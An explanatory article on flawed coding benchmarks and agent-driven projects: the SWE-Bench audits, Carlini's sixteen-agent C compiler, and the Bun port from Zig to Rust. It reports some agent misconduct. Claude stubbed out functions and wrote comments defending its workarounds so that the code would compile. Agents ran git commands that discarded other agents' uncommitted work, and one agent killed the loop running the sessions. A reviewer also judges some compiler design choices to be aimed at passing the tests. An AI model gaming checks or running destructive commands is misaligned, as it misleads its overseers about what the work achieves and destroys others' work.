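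The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI selected, which were difficult for a strong model. Even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 flawed ones make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That exceeds the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had previously estimated, and Epoch AI's page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Overly strict tests also favor models that remember the original fix. One task's tests needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the parameter. The task was one of 31 that the model solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

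OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented an audit of 100 random tasks from it, and the most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests required a wrong answer. The developers of a program called flipt had accidentally made "is not one of" do the same as "is one of", and the tests dated from before they corrected it. The same tests would be right for a port of that version of flipt, because the port is supposed to copy the old behaviour.

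OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Human reviewers marked 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a mostly automated review marked 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Human reviewers listed this as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. Datacurve, which publishes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

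OpenAI says many of the overly strict tests are that way because developers wrote them to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. Unstated requirements are less of a problem in a port, because an agent that can run the old program can find out what it does. Weak tests are still just as much of a problem. If the old program's developers never tested the case where only x has a missing value, an agent can get that case wrong and still pass every test.

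### Tests that work in another language

In one task that OpenAI audited, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the task description. A correct solution that used a different name failed before the tests checked its behavior.

In a port from Python to Rust, every unit test that calls the old code fails whether the new code is right or wrong. Instead of translating the tests, a team can wrap each Rust function so that Python can call it. The old tests then run unchanged, but the Rust function has to keep the old function's name, arguments and return type. For a large program, that means copying much of the original's internal structure, which the team may have wanted to change.

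End-to-end tests can run without changes on both versions, so the team can try them on the Python program before any Rust exists. If a test fails there, either the test is wrong or its result is not repeatable. The team can also insert faults into the Python program and see how many the tests detect.

Several projects rely on such tests. The tests for the JavaScript runtime Bun are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages it runs, so they do not depend on the language the runtime is written in. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) runs the same hidden tests on the old and new versions of a program. DeepSWE is not about ports, but according to Epoch AI its hand-written graders also check observable behaviour and do not require a specific implementation.

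Some of what a user can observe still depends on the programming language. If the Python program crashes on "abc", it prints a list of Python files and line numbers that no Rust program would produce. A test that compares the full text would reject a good port, so its author has to decide what to check, perhaps only that the program stops with an error. The approach is also harder to apply to a library, which other programs call directly rather than through a command line, or to a graphical program, where a shifted button may or may not count as a difference.

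## How agents work from failing tests: the C compiler experiment

A failed test gives an agent something definite to fix, and an unattended agent can repeat the following cycle for hours. It runs the tests, picks one that fails, edits the code and reruns the tests. If the chosen test now passes and no other test has started to fail, the agent commits the change (saves it to the project's history) and picks another failure. If the edit broke something else, the agent repairs or discards it. Because the agent commits only after these checks, it loses only the work since the last commit when the tests catch a bad edit.

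### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a job takes 500 steps, an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. Without any checks, its chance of getting all 500 right is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to s as ln s / ln p, where p is the chance of getting one step right. At 98% accuracy, an agent has an even chance of completing about 34 steps, and at 99%, about 69. For an even chance of completing 500, it would need 99.86% accuracy.

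Now add a check after every step, and let the agent retry whenever the check finds an error. An attempt is right with probability p. It is wrong, without the check noticing, with probability (1 − p)m, where m is the share of errors that the check misses. In all other cases the agent tries again, so the step eventually ends in one of those two ways. The chance that it ends right is

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

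If the check catches every error, m is 0 and the chance of completing the whole job correctly approaches 100%. Retries add only about ten attempts over 500 steps. If the check misses one error in ten, each step ends right with probability 0.98/0.982, or about 99.8%, and the whole job has only about a 36% chance of being right. That chance rises to 90% if the check misses one error in a hundred, and falls to 0.6% if it misses one in two. A check that is adequate for a short task can therefore be useless for a long one.

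The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the check never rejects a correct step, and that the agent can retry without limit. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Tests sometimes reject correct steps, and every project's budget limits the number of retries.

The formula's assumption of independence is doubtful too. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering largely avoided the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pattern in SWE-agent, an early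 coding agent. Edits by GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some edits are harder than others, which may explain part of the gap, but in either case a retry is less likely to work than the formula assumes.

It is also unclear whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant failure rate could explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Ord later concluded instead that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison across many tasks cannot settle this. An agent tends to fail hard tasks early, so the runs that last longest are mostly of easy tasks. The average failure rate would then fall over time even if it were constant within each task.

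An agent may recover from a wrong step by finding and repairing the mistake later. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers from errors, and about 60% do if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. These numbers are invented, but the same paper has evidence that agents often fail to recover even when they could. Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A harness that runs the tests and blocks a commit when they fail relies less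 on the agent to notice errors.

With good enough checks, runs can be extremely long. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving disks between pegs, in more than a million moves without a mistake. They used voting instead of tests, asking for answers for each move until one led all the others by a set number of votes. This works if each step is so small that the right answer is also the most common one. An edit to a large program is seldom that small, and two good edits may look quite different, so coding agents mostly rely on running the code.

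### Sixteen agents and one repository

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. Carlini asked for a compiler that was compatible with GCC, had no dependencies except Rust's standard library and could compile the Linux kernel. The agents had no internet access. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

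Carlini had tried the same project on earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The project's result therefore depended partly on the model's ability, since a loop of this kind was not enough for the weaker models to succeed.

The harness was a short script that ran Claude Code in an endless loop, starting a new session whenever the last one ended. The agent's instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. One agent accidentally ended the loop when it shut down every running copy of the program executing the script.

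Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in a container, an isolated environment on a computer. The agents exchanged changes through git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. To claim a task, an agent added a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose a different task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded its own and deleted the text file. The changes often conflicted, but the agents reconciled them.

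No agent was in charge of the others. Carlini let each one choose its own work, and it usually took the next most obvious problem. Some had standing assignments. One merged duplicated code, which language models tend to produce, and others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it generated, its overall design or its documentation.

Agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini instructed them to keep detailed notes on the project's state. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Starting afresh takes time, because the agent has to find its way around a large program, but it also removes a long record of past mistakes from the model's context. Sinha and colleagues' findings suggest this could help, although Carlini did not test it.

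### Tests for an agent to read

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and other feedback, and wrote that the verifier had to be "nearly perfect" because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Carlini found good existing test suites for C compilers and wrote scripts to build open-source programs. Carlini also watched for mistakes Claude made and designed new tests to catch them.

An agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working space, and thousands of lines of routine test output can push out more useful information. Carlini therefore had the tests print at most a few lines and write the details to a file. Each error went on a single line with the word "ERROR" and its cause, so that an agent could find it with a text search. The test software also calculated summary figures so that the agents did not have to count results themselves.

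Claude also has no sense of time and would "happily spend hours running tests". Carlini added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample varied between agents but stayed the same for each agent across runs. This let an agent know that a newly failing test had passed before and had since been broken. If the sample changed on every run, the test might just not have been in the previous one.

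But an agent that runs a 10% sample of the tests has a 90% chance of missing a change that breaks a single test. Sixteen independent samples of that size would cover about 81% of the tests, and sixteen 1% samples would cover only about 15%. A failure in the remaining tests goes undetected until another sample or a full run includes it, and other agents may build on the faulty change in the meantime.

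Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration, which automatically tests changes as programmers submit them, and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking existing code. In the calculation above, this lowers m for one kind of error, the regression. These checks can keep a harmful change out of the shared code, but an agent still has to find a way to add the feature without breaking existing code.

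### The stall on the Linux kernel

At first the work was easy to divide, because the test suite contained hundreds of independent tests and each agent could take a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent moved on to a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite or the language Lua, and tried to get it to compile.

The agents could not split up the kernel in this way, because compiling the whole kernel gives only one result, pass or fail. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so they made little more progress than one agent would have.

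Carlini used GCC, which already compiled the kernel correctly, to isolate the faults. A C compiler translates each source file separately, and a program called the linker joins the results. The two compilers can therefore each translate some of the kernel's files, as long as they follow the same conventions for how the compiled files fit together.

The new test software used GCC to compile most of the kernel and Claude's compiler for the remaining files, which it chose at random. If the resulting kernel worked, the failure did not come from the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If the kernel failed, Claude's compiler had miscompiled at least one of them, because the GCC files were known to be good. The software could then give some of the suspect files back to GCC and try again. If the kernel now worked, the fault was among the files given back, and if it still failed, there was a fault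 among those that remained. By halving the number of suspect files each time, an agent could narrow 1,000 files to one in about ten rounds.

Random sets also gave the agents different bugs to work on. Suppose Claude's compiler mistranslates 20 files of a large kernel. An agent that compiles every file with it may always get stuck on whichever fault appears first. If each agent instead uses it on a random 5% of the files, each set has about a 36% chance of containing no bad files, a 38% chance of containing one and a 26% chance of containing more. Most agents would then have bugs to fix, usually different ones.

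Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both of two particular files, and disappeared if GCC compiled either one. Halving the set of files can miss such a fault, because each half works once the two files are separated. Carlini reports that the agents also needed delta debugging, which systematically shrinks a failing set until removing anything more makes the failure disappear, and so can identify a pair of files instead of just one.

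This method is related to differential testing, but it checked whether the combined kernel worked instead of comparing two outputs. GCC supplied correctly compiled files for part of the kernel, so many small groups of files could be tested separately instead of getting one result for the whole kernel.

The episode is useful evidence for the weak form of the claim about delegation. With the same model and goal, the same agents went from getting stuck to compiling every file once they had a trusted program to check against. But it is a single case, and the new method helped in two ways, by locating faults and by stopping the agents from duplicating one another's work. The agents also did not come up with the method themselves; Carlini noticed the stall and wrote the new test software.

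The agents did not work entirely alone. According to Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's GitHub page, a person wrote test cases that Claude had to pass but never helped it debug or commented on its code quality. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reader's objection that a human engineer still had to "constantly redesign tests" and find a way past the kernel problem. Both descriptions are accurate, since Carlini delegated the programming but decided how to check it himself.

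### Results and known limits

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It built a Linux 6.9 kernel that booted on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the game Doom and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg. According to the project's GitHub page, which describes a later version of the code, PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests when built with the compiler. This is a good end-to-end test because PostgreSQL's developers wrote the tests without this compiler in mind.

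Carlini also lists many limits. On x86 computers, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler could produce correct code for this stage, but the code took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler called GCC instead, which Carlini described as cheating. An assembler and a linker turn the compiler's output into a program that can run. The agents' own versions were still somewhat buggy at the time of the report, and the demonstration used GCC's. The later version of the compiler has its own assembler and linker for all four processor types it supports.

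The compiler produced slower programs with every optimisation on than GCC did with all of its optimisations off. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, compared the two compilers on eight standard C benchmarks. Using Claude's compiler reduced performance by more than 70% on average, and some programs executed over ten times as many instructions. One benchmark consistently crashed on an ARM processor. The tests in the project's own repository compile a small program, run it, and compare its output and exit code with stored values, so they don't penalise slow programs. Carlini did assign an agent to improve the efficiency of the compiled programs, but assigning a task constrains an agent less than a failing test does.

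Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed. New features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked, which Carlini took as a sign that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

### What the tests left unmeasured

Two weeks later Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He called it a "competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept a sensible structure across so many parts of a large system, but several design choices looked to him like attempts to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem.

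Lattner gave three examples. He called the code generator a "toy", and its optimiser reread the compiler's assembly output instead of working on the compiler's internal representation of the program. The parser, which works out the structure of the source code, recovered poorly from errors and got some unusual cases wrong. The compiler also appeared not to read the system's header files, which declare the functions that the operating system provides and are often messier than ordinary code. Instead, it had built-in versions of whatever its tests needed. Lattner thought this last fault would keep the compiler from working well beyond its test suite, and cited the project's bug reports as evidence.

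Some of Lattner's criticism may be overstated. According to the project's GitHub page, the compiler has fifteen optimisation passes that work on the internal representation, and it requires the Linux system headers. The page also carries a warning that Claude wrote the documentation and that it may be wrong. Lattner's broader point does not depend on these details. Whoever adds the next feature can tell whether the compiler's design makes that easy or hard, but a user who compiles one valid program cannot. In this project, the agents themselves had trouble adding features.

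The most obvious gap in the tests is programs that a compiler should reject. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) tried the compiler on examples from a book about C. The compiler handled several rare features of the language but missed many errors, such as arithmetic on a whole record or two conflicting declarations of the same name. Chips and Cheese also found that it accepted code with incompatible types, which GCC refused to compile. Shape of Code attributes the missed errors to training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The format of the repository's end-to-end tests suggests another reason. Each test stores a program's expected output and exit code, so the tests cover only programs that are meant to run, and a compiler with no error checking could pass them all.

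### More failing tests, and eleven repairs

Even on valid programs, the compiler was much less reliable than its 99% pass rate suggested. Users tried it on random programs from Csmith and from YARPGen, a newer generator from the same research group. The compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026), who leads the group, wondered how deep the problems went and set up another test-driven loop.

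YARPGen works out what each program it generates should print, so it needs no second compiler for comparison. Whenever Claude's compiler got a program wrong, Regehr used a tool to cut the program down to a few lines that still showed the fault. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then had to fix the bug and add a test for it. In one case the compiler treated −8 as negative even though it had been converted to an unsigned number. In C, the conversion should wrap it around to 4,294,967,288 if the unsigned number has 32 bits.

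After eleven fixes, Regehr ran about 200,000 new YARPGen programs overnight without finding another miscompilation. Testing with about 200,000 Csmith programs also found none. The Csmith result is more informative because Codex had worked only from YARPGen failures, and a compiler fitted just to those would probably have miscompiled some Csmith programs. By the 3/n rule, 200,000 successes put the failure rate below about 15 in a million with 95% confidence, though only for the kind of program that Csmith generates.

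This is some evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Lattner's review. Regehr points out that the compiler could have been so specialised for its original tests that nobody could make it work in general, but this was not the case for this subset of C. Still, the generators produce only valid programs and leave out parts of the language, so they could not have found the missing error checks or any trouble with system headers. Regehr expected more basic bugs to remain outside the generators' range, and did not try to judge whether Codex's fixes were well designed.

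Codex also went badly wrong once, when the shortened program it received contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct output. Regehr noticed and threw the work away. An agent running unattended might have kept changing a correct compiler to pass a meaningless test.

Agents have since taken on similar projects with a simpler arrangement. In *Ginux*, Kurtzer described in October 2026 how a single long-running agent task produced a new operating-system kernel in eleven days. The kernel runs some existing Linux programs unchanged and can start the rest of a full Linux system. Kurtzer set the design, the milestones and the conditions for accepting each one, while the agent wrote, ran and repaired the code. Existing Linux programs are a natural test because it is clear whether they run. Kurtzer calls the result a research prototype, with narrow compatibility and no independent security audit.

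## A production port step by step: Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, agents took 11 days to translate Bun from Zig, a low-level language comparable to C, to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles website code and runs tests. Unlike Carlini's compiler, an experiment that no business depended on, Bun is a working product. Users download its command-line program over 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it.

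Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, directed the port and described it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, which Bun published in July. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner and the rest of the team. They used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Most of the published figures therefore come from the company that sells the model.

### Why the team wanted to leave Zig

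A program should free each piece of memory exactly once, after its last use. If it never does, it leaks memory and slowly uses more and more. If it frees a piece twice, or keeps using one it has freed, it may crash or corrupt other data. In JavaScript, a garbage collector frees unused memory automatically, while Zig programmers write each clean-up step by hand. Bun contains both garbage-collected and manually managed memory, and Sumner blames much of its instability on the difficulty of handling them together. In version 1.3.14, for example, the team fixed a crash that occurred when a program reset a compression stream while a write was still in progress.

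The team already ran its tests on every commit with a tool that detects memory errors, but the tool could only find errors in code that the tests ran. Rust's compiler checks every line and rejects most code that could use freed memory. Rust also runs clean-up code automatically when a value goes out of scope. Sumner's alternative was a strict style guide for the Zig code, which people would have had to enforce in code review.

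Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it by hand, and could not fix bugs or add features during that time. He says the team would never have done it. He set aside a week to try the new model and expected it to fail. He decided to keep the result a few days later, when a large share of the test suite was passing.

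### The porting guide and the table of lifetimes

Sumner chose to translate everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages. He also wanted the Rust to look mechanically translated from Zig. That would preserve Bun's architecture, let a reviewer compare the old and new code side by side, and leave the team with a program it already understood. Stylistic improvements could come later, as they did in the Ladybird port.

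Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude recorded the results in a file called PORTING.md. Without such a guide, agents working on separate files could have chosen different Rust types for the same Zig type, making their files incompatible.

A second file, LIFETIMES.tsv, dealt with lifetimes, the periods during which pieces of memory remain valid. Rust code often has to state lifetimes so that the compiler can check them, while Zig code leaves them implicit. Agents read every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and proposed lifetimes for the fields that were hard to express in Rust. Two more agents looked for faults in each proposal before it went into the table. Another round of reviews checked for conflicts between the guide and the table, and Sumner read both as well.

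The team then tried the process on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two checked that it behaved like the Zig version and followed the guide and the table, and a fourth made the corrections.

### Separate reviewer agents

The same division of work continued throughout the port. Sumner kept it because he thought an agent that has written code tends to favor accepting it, much as a human author does. Each reviewer therefore worked in a separate session without the implementer's reasoning, and was instructed to assume that the code was wrong and look for the reason.

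One of the faults they caught was in code that closes a pipe, a channel between two programs. Bun closes pipes through a C library called libuv. The call to close a pipe returns immediately, but libuv keeps using the pipe's memory until a final step frees it later. The new Rust code held the pipe in a variable that Rust automatically frees at the end of the block. libuv would have kept using the freed memory, and the final step would then have freed it a second time. The code compiled even though the port was meant to prevent exactly this kind of bug. The fix stopped Rust from freeing the pipe automatically.

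Bun describes three such catches out of "many" but gives no figures for false alarms or missed bugs, so it is hard to tell how much the reviewers contributed beyond the tests. The reviewers, like the implementer, were copies of Claude. A new session removes the implementer's reasoning, but programs from one model still tend to fail on the same inputs, as Nogueira and colleagues measured. Two reviewers checked every translated line, so both missed any translation mistake that later reached users.

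### Translating 1,448 files

About two minutes after the full translation started, the agents began to interfere with each other's work. One ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in a folder, including other agents' changes. Another ran the command that restores them, and then a hard reset discarded uncommitted work. Giving each agent its own copy of the repository would have filled the disk, so Sumner instead had Claude change the instructions so that agents could use git only to commit specific files and could not run the compiler or any other slow command. He then set up four copies with 16 agents in each.

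The commit log shows nearly 800,000 lines added on 4 May alone, compared with 1,009,272 in the finished change. None of the code worked yet, so most of the 11 days went into checking and repairing it.

### 16,000 compiler errors as a work queue

The Zig code compiled as a single unit. To make compilation faster, Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates, which Rust compiles separately. Crates cannot have circular dependencies, but parts of the Zig code had them. One group of agents worked out where the affected code should go, and another moved it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors.

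A compiler error is a convenient task for an agent because it gives a file, a line and a reason. For each crate, the harness ran the compiler once, saved the errors to a list and grouped them by file. The 64 agents worked through the lists in teams of four, with one agent fixing errors, two reviewing and one applying the corrections. They made 1,610 commits in this phase, all on 6 May.

Because the goal was to get every crate to compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with stubs, which have the right name and types, so they compile, but do none of the work. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours Claude had stopped doing both.

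### From a version number to six platforms

The first goal after that was to make `bun --version` print a version number, but the program crashed as soon as it started. Agents then worked through Bun's other commands, treating each crash record as a task, until `bun test` could run a test file.

From then on, the tasks came from the test suite. The tests are mostly TypeScript programs that call Bun's public functions or start Bun commands, so the team could replace the Zig executable with the Rust one and run the same files.

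Such tests can still depend on how a program works internally. One test has Bun parse a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and passes only if Bun reports an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the whole file and failed the test, though few users would mind the difference. The Bun team reports that it did not skip or delete any tests, but it could still have changed their expected results. This test presumably needed either such a change or a more deeply nested file.

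The agents first worked on batches of about 100 random test files. Some tests use up every available network connection or start around 10,000 processes, so Sumner limited each run's memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

When the team first ran the whole suite on its build servers, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and a day and a half after that every test passed on Linux. The team was targeting Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. By 11 May the suite had passed at least once on each of these six platforms, but later builds kept failing on one or another. On 14 May, after a build passed on all six, Sumner checked that the tests had actually run, tried some commands by hand and merged the change.

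On Debian Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions, which are the individual checks inside tests. The macOS and Windows runs had slightly fewer tests. The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 16 cents per line of the finished change. That excludes Sumner's salary and any work after the merge.

### What the engineer did

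Sumner set up about 50 of these automated loops and spent most of the 11 days watching them. He read the agents' output, and when he found a problem he usually had Claude change the loop's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. This makes sense when 64 agents may be repeating the same mistake. He also compared many of the Zig and Rust files himself and checked that the reviewers were catching the differences between them.

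The agents did more on their own here than in the closely steered Ladybird port, but the work still needed an expert. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, which began as a line-by-line port from another language, and he had firm views on how to organise a rewrite. Willison called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". An engineer who did not know the program might have needed much longer than 11 days, even with the same model and tests.

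### Nineteen regressions, and one in detail

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does different things. In simplified form, one such pair of lines was:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Both lines appear to check that a function returned the expected value, but the function also adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses for hot reloading, which updates a web page in the browser when a programmer edits its code.

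In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument before calling it, which always runs `insertStale` and adds the file to the list. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro that evaluates its argument only in debug builds. In release builds, which users get, the compiler removes the whole expression to save time, including the call to `insert_stale`. Release builds of the Rust port therefore didn't add the file, and hot reloading failed in some projects that used React.

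The bug could appear only in release builds, and only for certain kinds of project. The usual way to avoid such a bug is to call the function on a separate line, store the result and put only the comparison inside `debug_assert!`.

Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 and left a comment that a later phase should supply the real value. This reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. A third regression affected text in an encoding that uses two bytes per unit. If the text had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one, while the Rust version crashed.

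### Old bugs and unsafe code

The port was meant to copy Bun's behaviour, but it also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by the Bun team's count. They range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. One leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time a program bundled a project. After 2,000 builds, the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes, compared with 609 for the Rust version. The team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but did not trust the fix enough to merge it, because Zig has no automatic clean-up.

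Not all 128 fixes resulted from the change of language. After the merge, the team did 11 rounds of security review and improved its leak detection. It also began continuously fuzzing Bun's parsers, feeding them automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Some of these measures would have found bugs in the Zig code too.

The compiler's protection is also incomplete, because Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe`, which permits operations whose safety the compiler cannot check. On 21 May, Bun (2026) published an audit, labelled as AI-generated, that counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in the port. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe, many of them because Bun calls C and C++ libraries. It also found functions marked as safe that could still cause memory errors, and recommended fixing those first. Anyone can repeat the text search that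 produced the total, but the estimates are less certain because AI classifiers examined individual blocks only for the four most common patterns.

In July there were still about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering around 4% of the Rust code, and most of the blocks were one line long. The user Tero Piirainen takes the number as a sign that the port did not deliver the memory safety that was its purpose (Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). That goes too far, since the compiler now checks the other 96%, but an error in an unsafe block can still corrupt memory that safe code uses. The high count is unsurprising in a literal port, because the agents were copying a program that managed memory by hand. The test suite gave them little reason to remove unsafe blocks, since a test passes with or without them.

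### In production and since July

The agents had worked on every test in the suite until it passed, so none were held out. The first independent evidence came from people using Bun. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, two months before that version's general release, and according to Bun "barely anyone noticed", apart from a 10% faster start on Linux. Willison searched his copy of Claude Code and found Bun version number 1.4.0, when the latest public release was 1.3.14, which supports the claim that Anthropic was already using the port.

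Prisma, a database company, tested the Rust version for two faults that had affected its service. On the last Zig release, a test script used more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions. On the Rust version, it stayed at around 118 megabytes through 4,096 repetitions. The Zig release also reliably lost its database connections when a paused machine restarted, while the Rust version recovered. Prisma chose these tests because the old version failed them, so they are good evidence that the two faults were fixed but little evidence about whether anything else broke.

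Bun 1.4, the first stable version written in Rust, came out on 20 August. Making the tests pass had taken 11 days, but the release came 14 weeks after the merge and about six weeks later than Sumner had first announced. The team was also adding many features, so the delay doesn't show how long the port took to repair. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. In production, Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. The team attributes that drop mainly to changes in memory management, so Rust alone doesn't explain it.

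More regressions appeared after the release. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026), the notes for the 4 September update, lists 202 fixed issues and labels at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a command for deleting folders failed. These regressions shouldn't be added to the 19 earlier ones, because the notes don't separate mistakes in the port from mistakes in the many other changes in 1.4.0. On 5 September, *Bun v1.4.2* (Conway, 2026) fixed two regressions introduced in 1.4.1, one of which stopped programs built with the web framework Elysia from loading. Bun's tests evidently miss faults in ordinary development too.

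The team has since ported another program. In October, Sumner (2026) announced a checker for TypeScript code in *Bun v1.4.3*. It is a port of the Go version of Microsoft's TypeScript compiler and passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. This port also had a reference implementation and an existing test suite.

### Kelley's objection

The day after the July post appeared, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, replied to Sumner in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Because the test suite had missed many bugs in the Zig code, he asked why anyone should trust it to catch bugs in a million unreviewed lines of Rust. He also argued that developers eliminate bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, whatever the language.

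The code was "unreviewed" only in the sense that no person read all of it. Two agents reviewed every line, and Sumner relied on their reviews as well as on the tests. But the reviewers ran on the same model as the implementer, so the quality of the test suite still matters a great deal.

One possible reply is that a port only has to match the old program's behavior, not be free of bugs. If both versions crash on the same input, users are no worse off with the port. The old bugs are also a poor measure of the test suite, because any bug left in a program that passes all its tests is one the tests missed, however good they are.

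A test suite that detects none of a program's remaining faults can still detect most of the faults that a port introduces. Suppose a suite detects 95% of the faults programmers make. Over several years they make 2,000 faults and fix the 1,900 that the suite detects, which leaves 100 that it misses. If a port then introduces 1,000 new faults, the suite should detect about 950 of them, because no earlier testing has filtered them. In Bun's first full run, 972 test files failed, which shows that the real suite did catch many problems in the new code, although one fault can make many files fail.

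This answers Kelley's question in part, but the port in the example still has 50 new faults, and they affect users whose programs worked before. A rewrite also introduces its faults all at once, whereas a team that keeps the old code introduces them gradually. There is also no reason to expect the suite to detect every kind of fault equally well. Many of Bun's old memory errors occurred only when two events happened in an unusual order that tests seldom reproduce. The port could introduce new errors of the same kind, as the pipe example shows. Rust's compiler prevents many of them, but it could not prevent the error in that example.

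A bug shared by both versions can still crash only the new one. The Zig code contained an off-by-one error that made it use a position just past the end of a list, and the agents copied this error into the Rust code. According to Bun, the placeholder that reduced the file-name limit also made the error reachable, and the Rust version crashed.

When users depend on quirks of the old program, matching its behavior is also a stricter requirement than being free of bugs. A program written from scratch could reasonably treat an odd last byte as an error, but a port that did so would break existing behavior.

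Agreement is easier to check, though, since a team can run both versions on fresh inputs, as Kling did in the Ladybird port. Sumner describes comparing the two versions' code and running the same tests on both, but he doesn't describe comparing their outputs on fresh inputs. Random text in the two-byte encoding would have an odd number of bytes about half the time, so it would have exposed that regression almost immediately. The other two regressions would have been harder to find this way, since one required a project with hundreds of thousands of file names and the other required a hot-reloading session in a release build.

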